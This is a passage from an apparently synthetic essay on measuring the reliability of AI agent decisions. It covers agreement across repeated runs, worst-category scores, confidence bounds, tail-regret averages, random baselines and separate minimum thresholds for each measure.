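A tester should publish the results for each menu, with the number of runs and how often the agent chose each option. A principal can then recalculate the average for the mix of menus they expect to face. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) suggests summarizing such results by sorting tasks into those the agent solves in every run, in some runs and in none. For the fixed-error agent, the last group would contain the 2 percent of menus where voting can't correct the error.

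Evaluations should report agreement between runs alongside accuracy. They should separate menus where both runs were right from those where both were wrong, since an agreement rate alone combines the two. Some of the repeat runs should change the order and wording of the options, for the reasons given above.

The score for the worst category is also worth reporting, along with the number of menus in that category, because when categories are small, at least one is likely to score badly by luck alone. Suppose an agent is right 98 percent of the time in every category, and a tester gives it 50 menus from each of 20 categories. The agent has an 80 percent chance of scoring 94 percent or lower in at least one of them. Testing the worst category again on new menus would show whether the weakness is real.

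A perfect result also needs caution, because an agent that makes no mistakes on $n$ independent menus could still have a true error rate as high as about $3/n$, at 95 percent confidence. To conclude with the same confidence that the agent had at least a 90 percent chance of making a hundred decisions without a mistake, a tester would need about 2,850 menus without an error.

A report should include the size of the worst regrets as well as the mean. *Robustness Starts with the Objective* (2026) argues for using the average of the worst 5 percent of outcomes instead of a percentile, which ignores how bad the outcomes beyond it are. In the earlier example of two agents and 100 menus, the agent with ten $1 errors has a 95th-percentile regret of $1, while the agent with one $50 error has a 95th-percentile regret of zero and so looks better. Averaging each agent's five worst decisions gives $1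 and $10, which correctly ranks the agent with the $50 error as worse.

*Risk-Averse Decision-Focused Learning* (2026) recommends calculating this figure over all cases together when a decision-maker faces a stream of cases. The worst 5 percent then includes both unlucky outcomes and outcomes from types of case that the agent handles badly. Calculating a separate figure for each type and averaging them could hide a type where nearly every decision turns out badly.

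Each of these figures needs a random-choice baseline. On menus of two options, a random chooser agrees with itself half the time, so 60 percent agreement is a weak result. In Malenfant's original game, random valid actions achieved team success 11.7 percent of the time, but Fable 5 never did. An agent that does worse than chance may be following a rule that reliably leads to the wrong option, such as taking the highest visible value when that option is always unsafe.

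Combining these measures into one number would again let a good average hide bad decisions. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score because an agent that behaves safely 99 percent of the time could still cause a catastrophe in the other 1 percent. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends keeping the measures separate and setting a minimum for each before the runs begin, so that a high average in one area can't make up for a failure in another.
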